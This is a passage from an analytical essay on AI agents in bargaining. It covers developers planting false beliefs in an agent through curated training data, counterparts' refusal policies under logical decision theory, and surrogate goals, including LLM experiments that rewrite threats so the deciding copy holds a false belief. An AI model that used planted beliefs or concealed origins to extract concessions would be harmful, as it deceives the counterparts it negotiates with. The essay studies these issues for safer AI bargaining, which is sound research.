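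Even with full knowledge, an employer who gave higher marks to confident contestants was not making a mistake. The balls were right three times in four, and people who had done well on the test already tended to be more confident, so confidence was evidence of success. The experimenters could tell which black balls were accurate because they knew the scores. An ideal reasoner who, like the employers, didn't know the scores would also have rated the confident contestants higher.

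The scoring also meant that employers did not need to correct for the shared motive. Each employer had to divide exactly 200 percentage points among four contestants. In the first experiment, all four knew about the money before they judged themselves. If that had inflated their confidence equally, the fixed total would have cancelled out the inflation.

Employers do seem credulous in one respect, since they did not penalise boasting. Their evaluations kept rising with the number a contestant announced, even above 90%. Schwardmann and van der Weele also gave some employers a three-minute tutorial on spotting liars, but by chance only 7 of the 48 contestants in those sessions had received misleading feedback, too few to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Such a tutorial would be little use against sincere distortion anyway, because an employer would need to know what a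 contestant would have believed with no money at stake, and signs of lying such as fidgeting don't reveal that.

### Distortion without any falsehood

The table treats planting as all or nothing, but human self-deception seems to be milder. Soldà and colleagues studied one way it happens. Their participants took a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores, with a reward for accuracy. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first. Before either task, some participants could pick ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Others saw their results for ten questions that the experimenters had chosen to be representative.

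Those who had to persuade first rated their performance more highly, although the two groups had done about equally well. They still did so when money depended on accuracy, which suggests that they believed their ratings. Soldà and colleagues also found that people who expected to persuade chose feedback in ways that brought more good news, and that more confident participants were more convincing. The researchers ran the study online and repeated some of the conditions in a laboratory.

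Everything these participants learned about their answers was true. An owner could do the same to A by training it on genuine service reports for the machine and leaving out the ones that mention breakdowns. B would find no false document in the record. B would need to know which reports existed and who chose the ones A saw to detect the distortion.

A belief formed this way still has some value as evidence. Suppose selective evidence gives A a 0.95 probability of believing in the rival buyer if the buyer exists and a 0.3 probability if not. Learning of A's belief then raises B's estimate that the buyer exists from 0.2 to 0.44, compared with 0.69 if A were an honest learner. An incentive removes all of a belief's value as evidence only if it would have produced the belief whatever the facts were. If it only biased A's search, B should discount the belief less, but B can't tell how much less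 from the motive alone.

Knowing when an incentive arose can help show whether it shaped a belief. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and co-authors offered advisers a commission for recommending a particular option, telling some before they judged the options and others after. The advice was more biased when the advisers learned of the commission first. A dated training record would let B make a similar distinction. If A had already formed its view of the machine when the owner decided to sell, the hope of a good price can't have shaped that view, although the owner might still have picked A over other agents for holding it.

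### Whether observers discount enough

So far B has made the right correction. A critic could reply that real observers don't, so whoever plants a belief would still gain from it even when its origin is public. The best evidence comes from studies of advisers with conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when the adviser has disclosed the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because advisers feel they have given fair warning and expect their audience to discount what they say.

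The same team reported further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers whose conflict of interest was disclosed gave much more inflated recommendations than those whose conflict was kept secret. The people who relied on them knew the advice was biased but did not discount it enough to offset the extra inflation.

A trained belief doesn't grow when B learns about it, so A cannot exaggerate in response to disclosure, but its owner can plant a larger belief in the first place. Whether this works depends on how B discounts. If B takes two years off whatever A believes about the machine, the owner can plant a belief in twelve years instead of ten. If B ignores A's belief and returns to what it would have thought without A, planting a larger number doesn't help the owner. The formula behind the table matches the second case when B is sure the belief was planted, whereas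 people seem to do something closer to the first. Sah (2012) attributes part of the problem to anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a number one has already heard, even if that number deserves no weight.

Laboratory results on disclosing conflicts of interest disagree, and Cain and Banker (2020) offer an explanation in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They think a disclosed conflict remains dangerous in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. If A sincerely believes in its rival buyer, it resembles the doctor more than the liar, so people who inspected only A would probably discount its claims too little. The training record might correct this by showing that the developer deliberately ordered the several thousand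 documents behind A's belief. These experiments don't show how people respond when someone else has arranged for the speaker to hold a sincere belief.

The critic's reply is therefore plausible as a prediction of what human counterparts will do, but it doesn't give B a reason to discount too little. An AI counterpart could do the calculation explicitly, though it would still need good estimates of how often honest learners go wrong and how often developers plant beliefs.

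Discounting too heavily is also a mistake, one Sah notes that some people make. Every seller wants a high price, so if B ignored every belief with a motive behind it, it would ignore nearly all beliefs. Suppose A is honest and its belief should bring B to 0.69. If B stays at 0.2 and insists on 5, it gets 5 about 31% of the time and nothing otherwise. It averages 1.5, less than the 2 it could have had by conceding.

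Competition may reduce some of the bias that disclosure handles badly. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a market in which agents told clients about the value of jars of coins and stood to gain by making one jar seem more valuable. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients. A developer whose agents deal with the same counterparts every week has a similar reason to keep the agents' beliefs accurate, but the owner of a single machine who will never meet B again does not.

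## The view that deliberate distortions should be refused

Once the developer has planted A's belief, B does better by taking 2 than by refusing and getting nothing. On the third view, B should still sometimes refuse, because the developer decided whether to plant the belief by predicting how B would respond. Developers will plant more beliefs like A's if counterparts reliably concede the 8, but doing so will stop being worthwhile if counterparts don't.

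In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit shows both the appeal of this and its drawback. He imagines people who can all see each other's dispositions. Someone who always carries out his threats could enslave the rest, and Parfit's answer is to become a person who always ignores threats, since nobody gains by threatening such a person. But he then imagines a man with a bomb on a desert island who forgets that his slave has changed in this way, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave ignores him and both die. As with the householder's drug, Parfit thought it rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Defenders of the third view agree that it is rational to acquire the disposition, but think it is also rational to act on it.

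### Choosing a policy instead of an act

They appeal to logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent considers what would happen if its reasoning reached one conclusion or another, including the effects on anyone who can predict that conclusion. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops one version by comparing two problems.

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take just an opaque box, or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the player to leave the $1,000. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The player's choice can't physically change whether the $1,000,000 is in the box or whether the lesion is present. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares hold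 that the player should leave the $1,000 in the first problem and smoke in the second. The predictor used a model of the player's reasoning, so her prediction and the player's choice tend to match, much as two working calculators agree on a sum. The lesion contains no such model, and its link with smoking is only statistical.

B can ask whether A's belief is more like the lesion or the contents of the opaque box. If a real buyer withdrew without telling A, the belief is like the lesion, because A would hold it whatever B was disposed to do. If the developer commissioned its documents after working out that B would concede, the belief is more like the contents of the opaque box, because B's readiness to concede is part of the reason it exists.

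In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) make the point in terms of policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. In their example, someone steals an agent's source code and then blackmails it with a virus. Once the virus is out, refusing is worse than paying, so an agent that compares acts at that stage will pay. But an agent that compares whole policies will refuse, because a blackmailer who can read that policy in the stolen code has less reason to deploy the virus.

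Critics reply with cases like Parfit's coconut. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes one from the philosopher Will MacAskill, in which a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left two boxes. One will spray the player with glitter. The other contains a live bomb, in plain view, because the predictor expected the player to choose the glitter. Functional decision theory can recommend taking the box with the bomb, since players who would take that box almost never find a bomb in it. Many people regard this as a refutation of the theory. The essay proposes reading the theory as advice about what to commit to beforehand, and leaving open which act is rational once the bomb is in view.

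That more modest reading is enough for B in most negotiations, because B's builder can fix B's policy and publish it before B meets A. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), points out that agents who care only about the causal effects of their acts can make such commitments too. A penalty imposed by an outsider can also help. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of passages from Schelling's book, includes his remark that a severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect a potential victim. If B's owner faced a large fine whenever B conceded to a planted belief, no developer would expect B to concede. The deeper dispute about rationality matters mainly when B has no prior commitment and no reputation to protect.

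### Would the belief exist if nobody yielded to it?

B also needs to know which demands to refuse. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a test that Yudkowsky proposed for threats. Two players can each cooperate, defect, or press a third button that makes both lose 100. One player might threaten to press the third button unless the other cooperates, while planning to defect if the other does. Nobody would adopt this strategy against a rock, because a rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains nothing from being able to respond to such threats, but does gain from being able to accept trades that benefit both sides.

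For beliefs, the corresponding question is whether A would hold this one if nobody ever yielded to it. Mikhail Samin, who has written about how logical decision theory handles threats, gives the example of a driver who meets a boulder on the road. The driver should swerve if ordinary physics sent the boulder down the hill. But if someone became a boulder, or made one, because drivers swerve, Samin thinks the driver should not give way, even if whoever made the boulder had no particular driver in mind. By the same test, a tenant should pay the rent, because the landlord would evict a non-payer to let the flat to someone else even if tenants never gave in to the prospect of eviction.

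The driver in the earlier example, who takes a detour around a felled tree, is therefore making a mistake if somebody felled the tree because drivers take detours, but not if a logger felled it for timber.

A's belief in a fallback of 6 passes the test if a buyer is offering 6, or offered 6 and withdrew without telling A. It fails if the developer invented the buyer to get a better price. The test concerns causes, so it can give a different answer from a search for bad intentions. If training rewarded A for its share of each deal, and overconfident versions won larger shares because counterparts gave way, the belief fails even though nobody wanted A to be wrong. If a developer deliberately makes A overconfident because users find a cheerful assistant more pleasant, the belief passes, since the developer would have instilled it even if no counterpart gave way. The test is harder to apply to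 a real training record, in which several causes usually mix.

Parfit calls an announcement a warning if carrying it out would be worse only for the other person, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A sincerely thinks it will get 6 elsewhere, so from its own point of view its refusal to accept less than 6 is only a warning. The developer knows that a failed deal is worth 0 to its side, so by sending A it is in effect making a threat through an agent that believes it is giving a warning.

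### Refusing just often enough

Flat refusal can lose a lot when it fails to deter. Yudkowsky's own rule for unfair offers is milder. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder considers $5 fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to offer an even split. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes this policy as refusing $4 with 17% probability. It treats what others might see as a reputation for useful irrationality as part of a systematic way of deciding.

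An offer of $1 would be accepted slightly less than five times in nine. In the story Yudkowsky used to explain the rule, teachers stress to children that a refusal isn't retaliation, because a low offer could be an honest mistake about what is fair. The rule ensures that neither side gains by distorting its estimate of fairness. It also reduces the conflict between rival ideas of fairness that Kokotajlo feared. If one agent sincerely thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units and the other thinks 5 is right, they fail to agree about one time in six, and otherwise they both gain.

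Samin applied the rule to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. In his version, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash. Samin treats tossing a coin to decide who swerves as fair, which gives each driver 2 on average. If the other driver commits to going straight, a driver following the rule swerves 97% of the time. The driver who committed then gets an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The driver following the rule averages about −4, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

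In the division of ten, A demands 8 because of its belief, and B knows that 5 would be fair. B should accept with a probability just under 5/8.

| B's response to the planted belief | A's side gets, on average | B gets, on average | Share of would-be distorters B must deter to do better than conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 8 | 2 | – |
| Accept with probability just under 5/8 | just under 5 | 1.25 | more than 1/5 |
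| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | more than 2/5 |

The last column assumes that a developer who gives up on planting sends an accurate A instead, so B gets 5. If the rule deters a share *d* of would-be distorters, B averages 5*d* + 1.25(1 − *d*), which exceeds 2 once *d* is above 0.2. By the same reasoning, Samin's driver has to deter about half of aggressors, because the payoff from a crash is so low. The share the rule must deter therefore depends on the game.

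The case for refusing also depends on how much B would otherwise have conceded, and refusing is harder to justify if B already bargains well against deluded agents. A's belief rules out only deals below 6, so a tough B might get A down to a 6–4 split, and then Yudkowsky's original figure of 5/6 applies. B would average 3.33 under the rule and 4 by conceding, so it would have to deter two fifths of distorters to make up the difference.

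Smaller distortions are easier to deal with. If A believes its fallback is 4.9, it will still accept 5, so B can offer 5, stick to it, and lose nothing. B faces a choice that involves a loss only when the planted belief rules out the fair split.

### Whether B needs to know where the belief came from

Samin's post and his comments underneath it recommend two different policies. In the post, he considers an opponent that is literally a stone with a threat written on it, and advises treating it like any other player. On this view, an agent should respond to what the other side does and ignore what goes on inside it. This is an *origin-blind policy*, a rule for responding to a demand regardless of how it arose. His advice about boulders in the comments is an *origin-sensitive policy*, a rule that treats a demand differently if someone produced it to extract concessions.

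An origin-blind B accepts the 8–2 split just under five times in eight, whether the developer invented the buyer or the buyer withdrew without telling A. B needs to know A's true fallback, because if a buyer really is offering 6, 8–2 is the fair split and B should always accept it. B doesn't have to inspect A's history, though doing so may help, since the history is evidence about whether the buyer exists.

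The losses from blindness occur when A's mistake is honest. Each time B meets an A that is wrong by accident, B loses 0.75 on average under the policy and A's side loses 3. These losses achieve little, since nobody caused the mistake for profit, although they might encourage developers to keep their agents' information up to date.

An origin-sensitive B concedes to the honest mistake and applies the 5/8 rule only to the planted belief. This policy requires history inspection, and it gives developers a reason to make a planted belief look like a mistake. Suppose that B recognises a planted belief with probability *q* and otherwise concedes the 8. To prevent developers from gaining by planting beliefs, B has to accept the ones it recognises with a probability below 1 − 3/(8*q*). If it recognises three in four, it has to accept fewer than half of those. If it recognises fewer than three in eight,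 developers gain from planting even if B refuses every planted belief it recognises. An origin-blind B avoids this weakness because it treats disguised and obvious planted beliefs alike.

People seem to care where a low offer came from. According to *Ultimatum Game*, a reference article on the experiments, responders nearly always accept $5 and reject smaller offers more often the smaller they are. But they are far more likely to accept $2 if they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. The proposer didn't choose the limit, so rejecting the offer wouldn't teach anyone to be more generous. This somewhat supports the origin-sensitive policy as a description of human behaviour, though a proposer with a limit that everyone knows about is a much easier case than A.

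### A developer that will not be deterred

All of this assumes that the developer will stop planting beliefs once doing so no longer benefits it. DiGiovanni asks why B should be confident that it will. B has decided not to adjust its policy to the developer's, because an agent that adjusts can be exploited. The developer can reason the same way. It might expect many counterparts to give in to a fixed demand, and so plant the belief whatever policy B announces, leaving each side waiting for the other to adapt.

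A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the same trap in the game of Chicken. If a driver swerves for a machine that always goes straight, everyone has a reason to become such a machine. But a driver who refuses to swerve for it has already become one, and two such drivers will crash when they meet.

Yudkowsky objected in that discussion to the idea that agents must avoid learning about each other to escape exploitation. In his view, an agent with the right policy can safely read anything, because it will respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so B can safely inspect A. Soto agreed, but said the problem is that an agent has to decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond well to some opponents but lets others exploit it, and the right balance depends on which opponents it expects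 to meet. Two agents with different priors can each choose sensibly and still end up with incompatible demands.

Greater intelligence may not remove the difficulty. Soto compares it to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves because the opponent improves too. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to choose policies that give an opponent no reason to try to out-commit them. Soto answers that this is an idea of fairness and that nothing guarantees every capable agent will share it.

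*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* adds a motive for stubbornness that defeats the rock test. Its author imagines a threatener who punishes rocks, at a loss, to convince other victims that turning into a rock won't save them. A developer with thousands of copies of A on the market has the same reason to let the deal with B fail. A would then hold its belief even though B never yields, and B's policy would have little effect on that belief.

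The 5/8 rule is weak against this developer because it leaves a distorter only just worse off than an honest seller. If a modest share of other counterparts always concede, planting one belief in every copy of A is profitable on average. If half of all counterparts always concede, the other half must accept no more than a quarter of the time to prevent this. Once more than five eighths concede, planting is profitable even if the rest always refuse. The third view therefore requires something closer to a norm among counterparts than a clever policy for one of them.

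The reply to the symmetry objection is that the two sides' arguments may have the same form but not be equally promising in practice. DiGiovanni grants that a fair demand is compatible with more counterparts than an extreme one, and he doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm. He also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he objects that nobody has shown that they all will, and that the few with unusual values or unusual confidence could do a great deal of damage.

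That seems right, so the question becomes what share of developers respond to incentives. If individual developers tailor A to its counterpart, B gains from the 5/8 rule when more than a fifth of them respond, which is not a demanding condition for companies that want to make money. But the symmetry objection does show that B can't deduce this from the game alone. If B expects most distorters to plant beliefs regardless, the argument for refusing fails and B should concede.

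### From one game to a general rule

Wei Dai, who proposed an influential relative of functional decision theory in 2009, has a different doubt. He said Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Dai wasn't sure that a good solution exists. He thought agents might just try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can, or settle into some messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

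Much of this problem doesn't show up in the division of ten, where the fair split is obvious because both fallbacks are 0 and the units are worth the same to each side. If A's owner had done most of the work, or if the two sides measured their gains in ways that couldn't be compared, B would need a figure other than 5, and the developer might honestly prefer a different one.

B might also not know what the developer gains from a deal, in which case it can't calculate how often to refuse. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in. Dai pointed out that a driver who followed this advice literally wouldn't swerve for a rolling boulder, because its payoffs are unknown. Samin answered that under his theory the driver would swerve for a natural boulder. But the driver would have to know already that the boulder was natural, so when payoffs are unknown,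 the version of the policy that was supposed to ignore origins still depends on them.

The critics have the stronger argument on this point. The arithmetic behind the 5/8 rule is correct for a game with known payoffs and an agreed benchmark, but nobody in the discussion offered a way to derive the rule for games without them.

### Sending an agent that knows nothing of the plan

If agents swerve for natural boulders, other agents have a reason to look like boulders. Dai raised this puzzle too, and another participant in the discussion observed that companies already exploit it by sending out representatives with no authority to negotiate, such as customer service staff who can only turn complaints away. Schelling gave a similar example in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where a business hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency and so is no longer available to hear the debtors' pleas.

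A is an especially good representative for this purpose because it has no plan to exploit B and so nothing to confess. Refusing A's demand doesn't discourage it either, since A thinks it will get 6 from the rival buyer if the deal fails. A would expect to get an average of 8 × 5/8 + 6 × 3/8 = 7.25 from an opponent who accepts five times in eight, so it would see no reason to regret its stance.

The reply is that B's refusal is aimed at the developer rather than at A. The developer chose to send A, knows there is no rival buyer, and will average just under 5 if B follows the rule. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes this argument about agents that turn themselves into rocks. A refusal penalises the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock is left to receive it. On that reasoning, what matters is whether somebody who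 understood the situation chose to send the representative and would have chosen differently had they expected a refusal, whether the representative is a person, a contract or a deluded copy of the principal.

This is a good answer when B can see who sent A and why, but a less satisfactory one when the principal conceals A's origin. The commenter argues that concealment defeats itself, because if most rocks are the remains of unfair bargainers, everyone will come to suspect and refuse all rocks. That policy may well deter the bargainers, but it also harms every honest agent with an unusual belief. B can avoid this harm only by reading agents' histories to tell which are honest.

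The essay's author found another gap, which he thought might defeat his own case for optimism. Suppose B generally refuses to concede to planted beliefs but makes an exception for any developer that planted its belief before it could have known about the exception. Conceding to such a developer seems harmless, since B's policy did not influence it. But then a developer can still get its 8 by committing early and avoiding learning how its counterparts reason, so the commitment race resumes.

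The author allowed that the commenter's explanation of why commitment races end fairly might be more correct than his own, though he was now less certain that they do end fairly. As the author understood that explanation, a developer can be influenced by how agents like B decide without simulating B. The developer only has to guess, as any seller might, that an agent with a better fallback gets a better price, and plant the belief for that reason. Such a belief still fails the deliberateness test, because the developer was counting on somebody to yield. If B wants to discourage developers like this one, it should therefore ask whether they expected any concessions, and should not excuse them for not knowing who would make them.

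## Deliberately installed attitudes that the other side can accept

On the fourth view, B objects to A's planted belief only because it makes B worse off. A developer may therefore install an attitude deliberately and openly, and B has no reason to object to its origin as long as honouring the attitude leaves B no worse off than B would have been without it.

The best-developed case is the *surrogate goal*, a new and otherwise pointless goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats will target it instead of something the principal values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from a group that studies conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who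 might face an extortionist threatening to kill her unless she pays him. She makes herself care intensely that no one creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so the extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive.

This proposal is about goals, and only part of it applies to beliefs. A goal can't be false, so the woman can remember exactly why she acquired her horror of the sphere and still feel it, but A might drop its belief after reading the training record. The test of whether the other side loses anything still applies, because it covers any installed state that changes how an agent bargains. The other side also still needs to see that state.

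### The payoffs before and after

Suppose a rival firm demands 4 units of money from a shop. If the shop refuses, the rival will spend 1 unit on hostile advertisements that cost the shop 10. The shop's AI agent gives in three quarters of the time, and otherwise refuses because it doubts the threat or wants to discourage such demands. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, under which it must take a threat by the rival to burn 1 unit of its own money exactly as seriously as a threat to spend that unit on advertisements.

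| Outcome | Rival gets | Owner gets, if the threat is advertisements | Owner gets, if the threat is burning money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Average, if the agent gives in three times in four | 2.75 | −5.5 | −3 |

The agent counts the bonfire as a loss of 10, so it gives in as often as before, and the rival's prospects don't change. The owner doesn't care about bonfires and saves 2.5 units on average.

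None of this depends on the agent giving in three times in four. If it gives in with probability *p*, the rival averages 5*p* − 1 under either threat, while the owner's average goes from 6*p* − 10 to −4*p*, a gain of 10(1 − *p*). This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines as a change to the players' strategies that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

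Most changes to a game aren't safe in this sense. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two people should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would have played Chicken, which may be unknown. The shop owner only needs to know that the agent and the rival will behave the same way after the change as they would have without it, not what that behavior would be.

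### What the threatener has to see

If both cost the same, the rival has no reason to prefer burning money to advertisements, and any doubt about the agent's new goal would lead it to choose advertisements again. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests compensating threateners for this risk. The agent could do this by responding to a cheap surrogate threat as it would to a more expensive ordinary one.

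Even with the compensation, the rival can tolerate little doubt about whether the goal is genuine, at least in this example. Suppose the agent treats half a unit burned like a full unit of advertisements. If the goal is genuine, the rival averages 2.875, but if it is a ruse, the agent ignores the threat and the rival burns half a unit for nothing. The rival will prefer the surrogate threat only if it is more than 96% sure that the goal is genuine. Even if the rival lost nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat, it would have to be 92% sure, because it could fall back on a threat that it knows will work.

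Baumann saw that this certainty is hard to provide. Once the woman cares about the sphere, she has a strong incentive to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. So she does better to announce the change before making it. If the extortionist thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life, as he would have anyway.

Surrogate goals are also hard to make credible, because people infer each other's values largely from behaviour. Someone who tries hard to avoid death, for example, evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with ordinary life, so its holder will almost never act on it, and observers will see little evidence of it. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* concludes that a surrogate goal can't be both credible and non-interfering if behaviour is the main evidence about values. Its author, Baumann, thinks AI systems could avoid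 this problem, because developers might build them so that anyone can see their goals. Present-state inspection, which let A benefit from its false belief, would also make a surrogate goal work.

The threatener may also know things that the target doesn't. If the rival owns the local newspaper, the advertisements might cost it only 0.2 units, so threatening to run them would bring it 2.95 on average. To make threatening to burn a full unit equally attractive, the agent would have to give in to that threat 79% of the time, and the owner would lose 3.16 on average instead of 3. Being too generous also encourages extortion. If the surrogate goal nearly doubled the number of threats, the owner would be no better off than before.

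Baumann therefore wants the change to affect the appeal of making threats as little as possible. Changes that hurt threateners, such as a commitment never to give in, could provoke them to punish the target to discourage others from making similar changes. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about.

The holder of a surrogate goal may not want to keep it either. Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that it isn't stable. The sphere now matters to the woman, so she has a reason to protect it with yet another surrogate, or to stop caring about it. Baumann answers that she must also commit herself to keeping her new values. An agent that chooses whole policies, as logical decision theory recommends, could follow a policy of taking threats against the sphere seriously without editing its values.

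### Becoming tougher once threats are harmless

The calculation for the shop assumed that the agent would still give in three times out of four. Vojtěch Kovařík, who has analysed the proposal formally, argues that this assumption is the weak point. In his view, surrogate goals work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though nobody had invented them. He imagines a fairy who appears after the principals have sent out their agents and offers to replace the worst outcomes with milder ones. Everyone should accept, because it is too late for anyone to adjust. Real principals, however, can anticipate the replacement and adjust before they send out their agents.

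Kovařík's example is a merchant whose caravans cross bandit country. If armed bandits attack, a caravan gets 3 by surrendering and −2 by resisting. The caravan then commits to treating an unarmed demand like an armed one. If unarmed bandits stop it, it gets 4 by surrendering, because nobody tramples the goods, and 9 by resisting, because the bandits can't take them. If a share *s* of bandits come unarmed, a caravan that always resists averages 11*s* − 2 and one that always surrenders averages *s* + 3, so the merchant does better to order every caravan to resist once more than half of the bandits come unarmed.

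The merchant has kept the promise to treat both kinds of demand alike. But the bandits do better with real weapons if the caravan surrenders, so they have a reason to commit to real weapons in advance and ignore any goal they know a merchant installed to deflect them. If the merchant can see this commitment, the merchant's best response is to surrender. If both sides commit without seeing what the other has done, bandits with real weapons meet caravans that resist, which is the disaster the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent.

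Kovařík points out that if merchants' instructions vary at random and the profitable ones spread, resistance will spread too, without anyone planning it. He thinks surrogate goals will work in some settings and fail in many others.

In the discussion of Kovařík's analysis, another researcher proposed that the caravan make a stronger promise, to resist exactly as often as it would if unarmed demands didn't exist. Kovařík agreed that bandits could safely accept this, but he had no idea how a human institution could promise it, since a world without unarmed demands might have a very different history.

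Oesterheld replied that he knew about the assumption and didn't find it so unrealistic. He granted that there would be a problem if he expected to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years and made many decisions differently before then because of it. But an agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goal. He also described two parties who send lawyers to bargain for them, under contracts that pay each lawyer according to the modified payoffs and allow no other payments. The lawyers can know that their clients don't really care about the surrogate, but a lawyer who obeys a client's plea never to give in will still lose money.

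This answers the worry about instructions if the clients can't secretly renegotiate the contracts. It doesn't fully answer the worry about selection because, as Oesterheld acknowledged, a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer once conflict is less harmful. An AI developer could do the same by choosing the toughest of twenty candidate models, and the rival would notice only if it knew about the other nineteen.

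### Experiments with language models

The first requirement is to make an agent respond equally to both kinds of threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested four ways of doing this:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trained the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
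3. A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version, each in a separate conversation.
4. A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend money on pineapple pizzas, to check that models weren't giving in to every threat. They sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

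They first had to make the models' behaviour suitable for the test. Some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made equal treatment trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They therefore prompted the models to yield to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many rewriting requests that the three-step procedure produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 is now old, as are the other models they tested, which are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations.

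The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Another 1,216 scenarios involved money that might burn for reasons other than a threat, such as a fire or an art performance. The procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the simple prompt when models answered without reasoning first. It also had little or no effect on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, whereas the simple prompt greatly lowered some models' scores.

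The threatener in these experiments was a character in a written scenario, so it could not inspect the agent, doubt its goal or choose which threat to make. The experiments show that developers can produce the required responses, but they don't test whether a threatener who knew the goal was artificial would accept it as a target.

In the three-step procedure, the developer in effect gives a false belief to the copy of the model that makes the decision. That copy's goals are unchanged, but it has read a rewritten scenario and believes the company is threatening to spread rumours, when the company has really threatened to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues separated the conversations partly because a model that knew the truth might be less inclined to give in, since no harm would come to the user. The false belief leaves the threatener no worse off. However, a company that examined only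 the deciding copy would see an aversion to rumours and might spread them. It would have to inspect the whole procedure that produces the belief to learn that burning money works just as well, and the developer would want it to do so.

### Conditions still in dispute

In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that hasty commitments could rule them out first. For example, a developer might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach anyone.

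Much of the agenda deals with Kovařík's problem. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a counterpart might impose before taking part. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the counterpart had stayed out. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would stay out. An agent that demands 60% of a pie from everyone meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it not expected its counterpart to soften the consequences of a clash. The merchant who orders every caravan to resist fails the second condition in the same way. It isn't settled whether counterparts should insist on that condition.

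The order of events can matter. An agent that already dreads the burning of money will set its demands carefully to avoid provoking it. If the owner fixes the demands first and adds the surrogate goal later, nobody had anything to fear when setting them. A dated training record could show which came first. DiGiovanni also raises, more speculatively, the possibility that advanced AIs will make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory that generated the other side's commitments, which would make inspecting that history part of the bargaining.

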